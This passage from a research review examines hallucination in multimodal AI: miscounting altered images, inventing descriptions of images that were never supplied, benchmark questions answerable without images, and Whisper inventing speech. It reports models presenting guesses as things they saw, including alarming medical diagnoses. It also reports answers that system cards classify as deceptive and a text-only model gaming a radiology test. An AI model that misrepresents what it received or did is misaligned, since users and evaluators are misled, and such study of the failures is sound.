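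$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{25-k}$$

With $p = 0.7$ this is already about 98%. Real people tend to make the same mistakes on the same pictures, so voting corrects fewer errors, but a single person's accuracy could still be well below 97.5%. The participants had also passed a trial with ten pictures, six of them altered, so they knew to expect unusual counts. Even so, Vo and colleagues measured 93.75% accuracy for individuals who saw an animal for 2 seconds, which suggests that most of the gap is real.

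### What triggers the expectation

Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the name of each subject with a general term, so that "How many legs does this parrot have?" became "How many legs does this animal have?" Accuracy and the share of usual counts hardly changed. This result bears on a common explanation for the errors, which is that the encoder detects a dog's fifth leg but the language model still answers "four" because its training text so often describes dogs with four legs. If the words of the question triggered that answer, vaguer words should have made it less frequent.

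The expectation must therefore depend on recognising the parrot in the picture. The vaguer question alone gives no reason to answer "two", since most of the animals people write about have four legs. This also limits contrastive decoding. Without the picture, the model has no information that the question is about a parrot, so subtracting the scores it produces in that case can't remove an expectation about parrots.

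Vo and colleagues got a different result when they added names to their questions, for example by changing "this puzzle" to "this Sudoku puzzle". Accuracy fell by 4.75 points on average across two models. Most of the drop came from the chess diagrams, where accuracy fell by 17.5 points. It fell by only 1 point on logos, and it could hardly fall on animals because it was already below 0.1%. The two studies are compatible if a name has little effect when the model recognises a realistic picture at once, and more effect when the picture is a diagram.

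None of this shows whether the model learned that parrots have two legs from text, captioned photographs or both. The picture triggers the expectation, but the knowledge itself may still be a language prior. In the patterned grids, however, the expectation comes from the picture alone, because Vo and colleagues invented the grids and no text could have taught the model what to expect. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell that they changed. When a model miscounted that cell, 56% of the time it gave the number that would have fitted the pattern.

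The other half of the explanation is that the encoder does register the extra leg. Vo and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model whose language model has half a billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals and, for comparison, abstract drawings of four rectangles from drawings of five. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing gives 50%.

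| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Probe after the connector | 91.24 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The model itself | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, although a probe could recover the correct number from its activations with good accuracy. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the change and the language model overrides it.

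The results on rectangles make this less certain. There is no reason to expect a drawing to contain four rectangles rather than five, yet the model got only 65.52% of the drawings right, while a probe on its last layer got all of them right. So a model can fail to use information that a probe finds in its activity, even when no expectation overrides that information. The probe for legs may also have learned to recognise traces of editing instead of the number of legs, since it was trained on thousands of pictures in which an image generator had added the fifth leg to a finished picture.

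Vo and colleagues also cropped the pictures to show only the lower half of the body. The share of five-legged animals for which the model answered "four" fell to 78.30%, but accuracy also fell, to 41.95%. Accuracy should have risen if the expectation had been suppressing a correct count.

### Blurring, warnings and attention

Alzahrani and colleagues tried to weaken the expectation or strengthen the evidence in larger and newer models. In one experiment they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, so that the subject was harder to recognise. In another they warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to "count only what you actually see".

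The third experiment changed the models' attention. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each decide how much weight to give to every token, including the visual ones. A head computes a score $z_j$ for each token $j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The researchers multiplied the exponentiated scores by a factor $m_j$ first:

$$w_j = \frac{m_j\, e^{z_j}}{\sum_k m_k\, e^{z_k}}$$

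The factor $m_j$ was 2 or 3 for tokens showing the altered part of the subject. For tokens showing the rest of the picture, it was either 1, which changes nothing, or 0, which hides those tokens. Text tokens kept a factor of 1. If a head gives 5% of its weight to a rabbit's ears, a factor of 3 raises this to about 14%. The researchers changed only the 5 to 10% of heads that already concentrated most on the right area.

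The table shows the results on altered pictures, in percentage points, along with those of a later experiment in which models could reason before answering.

| Change | Rise in accuracy | Fall in usual counts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything else | 4.3 | 4.8 | 16 |
| Warning | 4.3 | 4.8 | 16 |
| More attention to the altered part | 3.3 | 4.0 | 14 |
| Reasoning | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

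Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence but don't use it enough. The attention experiment is their best evidence for this, because it adds no information beyond what the encoder supplied. But they tried 12 settings on each model and reported the best result, which they describe as an upper bound. Choosing the best of 12 tends to produce a gain even if the method does nothing. For Gemma 4 31B, the gain was 0.9 points, or five pictures out of 554.

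Vo and colleagues also found that attention to the altered part was higher when the models answered correctly, by 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma 3 4B. Lack of attention may cause the errors, but differences between the pictures could also explain part of the gap. The models were wrong more often when something was missing, and an area with a missing ear may attract less attention than one with two extra ears. Models can also answer wrongly despite strong attention, as when Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles of an altered Audi logo and answered "four".

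Each of these changes closed about a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures. Even if the gains from all four added up fully, they would total less than 16 points. The changes may be too weak. Blurring, for instance, can't hide that a feathered wing belongs to a bird. Or the models may not be able to produce a usable count even when they stop giving the usual one.

An experiment by Vo and colleagues supports the second possibility for at least one model. They showed o4-mini two labelled examples, one animal with four legs and one with five, and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, so the hint removed most of the expectation of a normal animal, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. In nearly four out of five cases, o4-mini gave a different wrong number.

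GPT-4.1 did much better with the same help, rising from 9.52% to 60.81%. But three quarters of the test animals had five legs, like the one in the altered example, so the model could have scored well by copying that number. The participants in CounterCount needed no such help. They scored 97.5% without the warning about altered images and 97.8% with it.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning might help a model guess less, because it can write down each leg as it finds it. Vo and colleagues sorted the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 by reasoning length. Accuracy rose with length to about 40% and then fell. The share of usual answers kept falling after accuracy peaked, so very long reasoning mostly replaced the usual answer with a different wrong one.

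This pattern doesn't prove that the extra reasoning did harm. The models set their own reasoning length, and they may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them. The subject matters too, since a long list of pieces is more useful for a chessboard than for a puma. In more than a third of cases o3 did not reason at all, which Vo and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, controlled the length directly. They averaged a model's internal activity over long stretches of reasoning and over short ones, and took the difference as a direction that stands for length. Adding a multiple of it to the activity makes the model reason for longer, and subtracting it makes the model stop sooner:

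$$S' = S + \alpha\,(S_{\text{long}} - S_{\text{short}}), \qquad -0.15 \le \alpha \le 0.15$$

Accuracy again tended to rise with length and then fall, and it peaked at a shorter length on questions that mainly required looking at the picture than on mathematical ones. When the researchers left the reasoning section empty, the models did worse on both kinds of question. These results are better evidence that length affects accuracy than the answers Vo and colleagues sorted, although pushing a network's activity in an artificial direction might also impair the network in ways unrelated to length.

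Liu and colleagues suggest that the model attends less to the picture as its reasoning gets longer. Some of that decline is automatic, because the weights of an attention head add up to 1 and a longer text leaves less for the picture. But attention to the user's instruction rose at the same time, which a longer text would not cause by itself.

They also compared eight reasoning models with the versions of Qwen2.5-VL they were built from. The reasoning models made more errors on five tests of perception. The increase was smaller for models trained with reinforcement learning alone than for those that had first learned to imitate written examples of reasoning. All the models had 3 or 7 billion parameters and came from one family, and their developers had used different training data, so the comparison can't isolate which part of the training caused the extra errors.

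*When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), first posted as *The Mirage of Multimodality*, also found that reasoning models did worse than the ordinary chat models they came from, though it doesn't test counting in particular. It uses 5,000 images, most of them misleading, and people wrote three questions for each. The easiest asks about something plainly visible, the next contains a misleading cue, and the hardest builds on a false premise. One of the hardest begins with the claim that horses are as intelligent as a five-year-old child and asks whether they can now play the accordion sitting down. Average accuracy across more than 50 models fell from 81.85% on the easiest questions to 55.37% on the next and 44.96% on the hardest.

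Fang, Cao and colleagues also told five chat models to reason step by step. All five became less accurate, by between 2.8 and 8.3 points. The instruction didn't change the models' weights, so differences in training can't explain the drop. In the researchers' view, step-by-step reasoning makes a model commit to its first interpretation and elaborate on it instead of considering others.

By contrast, reasoning raised accuracy on CounterCount's altered pictures by 3.8 points, or by 4.6 when the models had to supply the number themselves. The questions may account for the difference. If a question contains a false premise, reasoning from it can compound the error. "How many legs does this parrot have?" contains no such premise, and reasoning gives the model a chance to check its first answer. The models are also newer, and developers may have improved how they train models to reason about pictures.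 But the gain was measured in a single run of four models whose word choice was partly random, so its exact size is uncertain.

### Zooming in and pointing

Written reasoning can direct a model's attention to a different part of the picture, but it can't add visual detail. A model can get more detail by using an image tool to crop and enlarge part of the picture, because the encoder then processes the crop as a new image and produces new visual vectors.

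Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini without tools to the version in ChatGPT, which could run Python code to crop and zoom. Accuracy was 23.18% without tools and 25.08% with access to them. The gain was small partly because the model used the tools for only 29.66% of the questions. When it used them, it was right 51.59% of the time, and its accuracy kept rising with the time it spent instead of peaking and then falling.

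The tools probably help less than these figures suggest, because the model chose when to use them and may have chosen questions it would have answered well anyway. When o4-mini used tools, it got 68.75% of the logos right but only 8.33% of the animals. Enlarging a car's logo reveals detail that was hard to see, because the logo takes up a small part of the picture, but a puma's legs are already large. Yet o4-mini used its tools on 39.56% of the animals and only 10.87% of the logos.

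Models trained to point at what they count did much better on the altered animals than the five commercial models, which averaged 2.12% correct. Moondream, an open model with 2 billion parameters, has a counting function that returns the position of every object it finds, and the length of that list gives the count. It got 74.36% right. Molmo 72B, which was not required to point, got 48.90% right overall and 90.11% when it did.

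Vo and colleagues instructed the five commercial models to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and then give the total, but this raised their accuracy on animals only from 2.12% to 2.80%. A small model with suitable training could detect the extra leg, so the larger models' failure on animals was not an unavoidable result of combining an image encoder with a language model. However, pointing does not work for every kind of image, since Moondream got only 1.79% of the game boards right and none of the patterned grids.

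## Answers about images that were never supplied

In the experiments described so far, the model always had a picture, even if it answered from memory. But an upload can fail, or a program can drop the file before it reaches the model. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied cases where models describe the missing picture anyway. They call such an answer a mirage and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to a real picture. In a mirage, the model invents the whole picture and bases the rest of the conversation on it.

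### Two hundred questions with nothing attached

Their test, Phantom-0, consists of 200 open questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that range from brain scans to floor plans. A typical question is "Identify the bird species in this photograph." Asadi and colleagues sent the questions through the models' APIs, with no image and no further instructions. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. These were leading models in late 2025 and now have newer successors.

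The details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle, and each listed features supporting its answer. Three models asked to name an object in the sky answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon. Because their answers differed so much, the models are unlikely to have been recalling one particular test picture.

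Small changes to the request had large effects. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, most models answered as if they had seen the missing image 90–100% of the time. Models pointed out the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through APIs, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. A program that adds such a line automatically could therefore suppress the warning when a file is lost.

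Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to flag every answer that mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and counted the rest as mirages. This makes the rate too low where a model described an imaginary hawk in detail but added "probably", since that answer would not count. It also makes the rate too high, because a model that declined to interpret medical images at all could count if it didn't mention that there was no image. Some questions also contain a second false premise. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies a fracture as well as an X-ray, and many models go along with false premises even when they have the picture.

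None of this is likely to overturn the main finding. A 60% rate on 200 questions has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. The error rises to about 15 points for a category of ten questions, so differences between single categories mean little.

### Imaginary patients

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that they hadn't attached: a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue sample. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, and sometimes the model gave none, but it named a disease far more often. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

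*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a paper from October 2026, suggests a way to understand this. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a model without the right image answers as if it had filled in the image from the question. In symbols, such a model would average over all the images that the question might be about:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{images}} p(\text{image} \mid \text{question})\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{image})$$

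People who ask for a diagnosis of a mole are often worried about it, and medical images on the web probably show disease more often than health. A model with accurate expectations about such images would then favour disease too. Asadi and colleagues describe Gemini's tendency to diagnose disease as a bias towards alarming interpretations. But they didn't compare it with Gemini's diagnoses of real images sent with the same request, so we can't tell whether the missing image made the diagnoses more alarming. Gemini's clearer error was presenting a guess as something it had seen. A patient whose upload failed could read that a mole looks like melanoma without any way of knowing that the model never received the photograph.

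### How much of a visual test can a model pass blind?

A missing-image answer can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six well-known tests of image and video understanding, first with the images and then without them, and computed a "mirage score":

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests at the upper end.

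The ratio gives credit for lucky guesses. On a test of yes/no questions, such as the radiology test VQA-RAD, guessing gives 50%. A model that read every scan perfectly but could only guess without one would have a mirage score of 50%. If its accuracy with the scans were 60%, its mirage score would be 83%, although the words told it nothing. A fairer ratio subtracts the accuracy $c$ that guessing would give:

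$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images} - c}{\text{accuracy with images} - c}$$

For three of the tests, Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, so the correction is easy. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects and has four options per question. MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy) have five. All figures are percentages.

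| Test | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
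| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |

After the correction, the models kept between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance accuracy, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to require an image. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the three with images, kept the least in every test.

The counts also contradict the paper's claim that the accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy the images added. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro got 37.9% right without images, and the images added 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, the figures were 32.1% and 36.7 points. The counts may come from a different run than the claim.

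The correction may be slightly too large, because a model that declines to answer loses the points it would have gained from lucky guesses. But the prompts for these three tests included the instruction "MUST select exactly one answer", which leaves little room for declining. This instruction also makes the score less useful for measuring confabulation, since a model has to pick a letter whether it has registered that the picture is missing or is describing an imaginary one. The mirage score is therefore better evidence about the tests than about the models, because it shows how far the answers can be inferred from the text alone.

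Models can answer correctly without the image in several ways. Many medical questions include a case history from which a doctor could guess the diagnosis. Questions from public tests also end up in training data, and Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate when the prompt named the test.

Test-writers also leave patterns in their questions that a model can use to answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, without providing the X-rays. On a private set of ReXVQA questions, this "super-guesser" beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

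The small model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, and the radiologists presumably hadn't practised on any, so its higher score doesn't mean that it is better at radiology than they are. But a model can get the top score on this test without seeing any X-rays, so a high score can't show that another model reads X-rays well, and neither can a fluent explanation.

### Throwing out the questions that give themselves away

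Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the models being compared answers correctly without images. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, B-Clean removed 1,302 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, or 75%.

Many of these questions were probably fine. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is

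$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 58\%$$

so B-Clean would remove 58% of a test whose words gave nothing away. The calculation also works backwards. A question that no model can work out from the words survives with a probability of about 42%. The 428 survivors would then be what is left of roughly 1,010 such questions, and about 590 good questions would have been lost to lucky guesses. That is 45% of everything removed. Real models tend to favour the same wrong options, so their guesses are not independent and the true loss may be smaller. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order, would remove fewer good questions.

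Scores on the cleaned tests are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, cleaning lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with images from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. B-Clean keeps only the questions that a model got wrong without the image, so if the model gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. Low scores could mean that the images hardly changed the model's answers, but the remaining questions may also be unusually hard or have errors in the answer key.

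Asadi and colleagues point out that the cleaning changed the models' ranking on two of the three tests. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. The margins after cleaning were 1.1 and 2.0 points, or about five questions on one test and ten on the other, which is well within the sampling error. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three tests before and after the cleaning. Asadi and colleagues also warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models not used in the cleaning.

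### Told to guess

Before *Mirage*, people who built visual tests often looked for weak questions by telling a model that the image was missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. A split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times if the instruction made no difference.

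Their explanation is that the model has two ways of working. When it is told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the explicit information in the question. When nobody mentions that the image is missing, it behaves as if it had one and uses hidden patterns in the test that it otherwise wouldn't.

The wording of the instruction allows simpler explanations. Asadi and colleagues added it to a prompt that still told the model to answer from the image, so GPT-5.1 received contradictory directions and may have refused to choose more often. A request for a "best guess" may also lead a model to reason less. The instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to write down a reason for its choice, which the other prompt didn't. Or perhaps inventing a picture helps a model reason. Working out what kind of slide would fit the question and one of the options could help it recall relevant knowledge, even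 if the test has no hidden patterns.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling the model that the image is missing, without asking for a guess or a reason, then counting refusals and measuring the length of the reasoning. Whatever the cause, test-builders who rely on the guessing instruction will miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

### Where the habit comes from

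Asadi and colleagues suspect that models answer questions about images they were never given because training rewards the right answer whether or not the model used the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* adds that the usual training loss never covers responses to blank or unrelated images, so models aren't trained to object to them.

Asadi and colleagues go further and call mirages a systematic artefact of joint training on images and text. Their experiments don't establish this, because they didn't put the Phantom-0 questions to text-only models, or to the same model before and after visual instruction tuning. They acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference and call for controlled training experiments.

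The super-guesser never processed an image, but it learned from questions and answers alone to write about X-rays as though it had seen them. This suggests that a model can learn to describe missing images without being trained on images. If multimodal training does add this error, it may do so mainly through the text that accompanies the images, and different text should then help to remove it.

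### Rewarding a model for admitting the gap

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), earlier models often invented an answer when something they needed was missing. OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. For some of these tasks, OpenAI removed important content from the user's request. The system card gives the example of a question about an image that isn't available.

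OpenAI measured this effect by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It classified 87% of the answers from its earlier reasoning model o3 as deceptive, and 9% of those from gpt-5-thinking. "Deceptive" means that an answer misrepresents the model's reasoning or what it has done.

The two models differ in many other ways, so the reward can't explain all of the improvement. It probably explains much of it, though, because the improvement was largest on the tests most like the training. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tools that a question required, as it had also done in training, the rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases in which it should abstain, compared with 44% for o3. Learning to admit that a chart is missing seems to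 carry over only partly to other unanswerable questions.

The 9% looks hard to reconcile with the rate of over 60% that Asadi and colleagues found for GPT-5. Three differences between the tests could explain it:

- **The questions.** A question about a value in a particular chart can't be answered without the chart, and OpenAI had trained the model on similar requests. "What is the common name of this plant?" invites a plausible guess.
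- **The reasoning.** OpenAI's figure is for a model that reasons before it answers. Asadi and colleagues tested some versions of the GPT models with reasoning switched off, which gives a model no opportunity to notice the gap before it starts to answer.
- **The grading.** OpenAI counted the answers that its classifier found deceptive. Asadi and colleagues counted every answer without an admission or a sign of doubt, which is a much wider net.

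How much each of them contributes is unknown. Grading one model's answers to both sets of questions by both methods, with and without reasoning, would show this.

### "Only output an integer"

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gave results for the next two reasoning models on the CharXiv questions without charts. This time OpenAI separated prompts with strict rules about answer format, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones. The table shows the percentage of failures.

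| Prompts | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Lenient output format | 34.1 | 54.0 |

A strict answer format brought GPT-5.2's failure rate back to slightly above o3's 87%. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing instructions over abstaining. If a user demands only an integer, for example, the model has to break that rule to answer "There is no chart" instead of a number such as "42". Some other change between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 must also have contributed, because GPT-5.2 failed 20 points more often even on the lenient prompts. The strict format also made practically no difference to GPT-5.1.

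GPT-5.1's 34% is also far above the 9% in the earlier card, but the two figures may not be comparable. OpenAI says the later one measures whether the model attempts an answer, and a model can do that without misrepresenting anything, for instance by saying that it is guessing.

The strict prompts matter in practice because software that calls a model usually requires an answer in a fixed form. A person reading a paragraph about a chart might notice that something is wrong, but a program that receives "42" will store it. The multiple-choice prompts in *Mirage* similarly restrict the form of the model's answer.

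A model's results on this test can also get worse while the model improves in general. OpenAI estimated that deceptive answers in real ChatGPT conversations fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2, but most of those conversations presumably had nothing missing. Asadi and colleagues likewise found that the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher mirage rate than older ones.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published results on the missing charts for its later models, and the checks it has described since would probably not catch the problem. The image tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use harmful requests that the model should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by replaying past ChatGPT conversations, but leaves out those with images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does report a related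 weakness in text conversations about health, where GPT-5.4 was worse at asking for more context when information might be missing.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company measures "input hallucinations" separately from false statements about the world. On prompts that refer to missing context, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.8%, which suggests failure rates of roughly 6% and 8%. These figures aren't specific to images, and a missing image may be harder or easier to notice than a missing document.

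### Blank images and wrong images

A file can also arrive blank, or belong to somebody else. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares a model's answers to the same question with the right image, with a blank one and with a real image of the right kind that isn't the one the question is about, such as another patient's scan. The first stage of the proposed training teaches the model which image belongs to which question. It uses a loss called InfoNCE, which in its basic form is

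$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\,s(\text{question},\ \text{right image})}}{\sum_{\text{images}} e^{\,s(\text{question},\ \text{image})}}$$

Here $s$ is a score for how well an image fits the question, and the sum covers the right image and several wrong ones. The loss falls as the right image's score rises above the others.

After the training, the model no longer answered as if it had the right image when it was given a blank one. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. This is to be expected, because nobody could tell that the X-ray was the wrong one unless the question mentioned something it contradicted. The trained model also sometimes declined to answer when it did have the right image. A fair evaluation has to report both kinds of error, because a model that always claimed to see no image would score perfectly on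 Phantom-0.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

An answer about a missing image is easy to recognise when the researcher knows no image was supplied. It is harder to tell whether a model that has an image is using it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this from the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (32 billion).

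They first labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in very similar words with and without the image. If the model objected when the image was missing, they labelled the answer it gave with the image as normal. They then had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in four ways and looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another to a normal one. Both wordings in such a pair have the same meaning and use the same image, so the topic can't reveal the label.

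Finally, they trained probes on the models' internal activity to tell the two kinds of answer apart. For comparison, another classifier used only the words of the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers each classified correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Test | Examples | Words only | Probe | Probe on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | VQA-RAD | 98 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
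| | MMMU-Pro | 48 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| | MedXpertQA | 18 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | VQA-RAD | 222 | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| | MMMU-Pro | 314 | 54.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
| | MedXpertQA | 202 | 45.5 | 57.2 | 76.2 |

On VQA-RAD, the ordinary probe scored about 13 points higher than the classifier that saw only the words, in both models. This is reasonable evidence that the activity contains some information about whether an answer is mirage-like. But the advantage was small in several other rows, and 18 examples are far too few to train on. Ben-Levi and colleagues also picked the best of several ways of averaging the activity, which slightly inflates the probes' scores.

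The last column is less impressive than it looks, because the probe only has to detect whether the model's answers with and without the image differ to get the label right. Its input was the difference between the model's activity with the image and without it, usually averaged over the words of the answer, and the labels come from comparing the same two answers. In the normal cases, the answer without the image contains an objection such as "I can't see an image", while in the mirage-like cases the two answers are almost identical.

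Ben-Levi and colleagues found no sign of the label in the image encoder or the connector. They were very unlikely to find one for the paired answers, because both answers in a pair are about the same image and the encoder never receives the question.

They also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They base this partly on how much the question alone helps a model find the correct answer $a^*$:

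$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid \text{question}) - \log p(a^* \mid \text{"What is the answer?"})$$

For Ovis2.5, PHI averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so a typical question made the correct answer about three times as likely. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, meaning the questions tended to make the correct answer less likely. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from false images.

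The support is weak because PHI is based only on the correct answer. If a question about pneumonia leads a model to favor "yes" and the correct answer is "no", PHI is negative even though the model's answer came from the text alone. Another result counts against a simple division into two kinds. The researchers sorted the questions from MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA by whether a person would need the image, and training probes on each group separately didn't make them more accurate. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis and describe their main finding as a correlation. Testing whether the link is causal would require changing the activity that the probe reads and checking whether the model then starts to object to a missing image.

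Someone who only wants to know whether an answer depended on the image can check more directly by running the model again without the image and comparing the answers. Asadi and colleagues report that a system built on such comparisons eliminated mirages in the interpretation of heart images while preserving diagnostic accuracy. This method needs at least one extra run per question. An ordinary probe doesn't need the extra run, but in the table it was right at most about three quarters of the time. The more accurate probe on the difference also needs a second run.

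## Invented speech and sounds

Almost every recording has stretches with no speech, such as when a speaker pauses or the microphone picks up only a fan, whereas people rarely send a model a blank photograph on purpose. A model that takes sound as input therefore has to learn that sometimes nobody spoke and nothing happened. Speech recognition is a good way to test this because a person can check every word of the transcript against the recording.

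### Sentences nobody spoke

The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 recordings, each about one sentence long, through Whisper in the spring of 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

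The text Whisper invented tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed every recording twice and looked for transcripts that differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In one run, Whisper added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and in the other it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers confirmed by hand that Whisper had invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true share was probably higher, because this method misses inventions that come out the same both times.

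The 187 recordings produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these harmful. Some added violence, such as a killing in a story about a boy and an umbrella. Others added names, family relationships or illnesses, or ended with a web address or "Thank you for watching!"

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Pauses and other stretches without a voice made up 41% of the recordings with aphasia and 15% of the rest. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, education and other factors, going from 15% to 41% without a voice raised the odds of an invention by about 28%, and ten more spoken words raised them by about 75%. Long pauses therefore increase the risk but only partly explain the inventions.

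These rates are out of date. When the researchers retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it invented text for only 12 of them. Chance variation between runs can't explain such a large drop, because 83% of the spring transcripts of these recordings contained invented text. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same recordings, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed.

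### Why a decoder fills a silence

Whisper has an encoder that turns up to 30 seconds of sound into vectors and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time, as a language model does. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, points out that the decoder has no token for silence. It can only end the transcript, so the correct output for a silent recording is the end marker alone.

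A speech decoder can learn to write words for silence if quiet clips in its training data come with stray text, just as an image model learns to add forks from captions that mention forks not visible in the picture. Suppose a hypothetical training set has 100 equally quiet clips, of which 40 are transcribed as "Thanks for watching", 35 have no text and the rest have various other text. A decoder that has learned these proportions and always chooses the most probable token will write "Thanks for watching" for every such clip, although only 40 of the 100 had that text.

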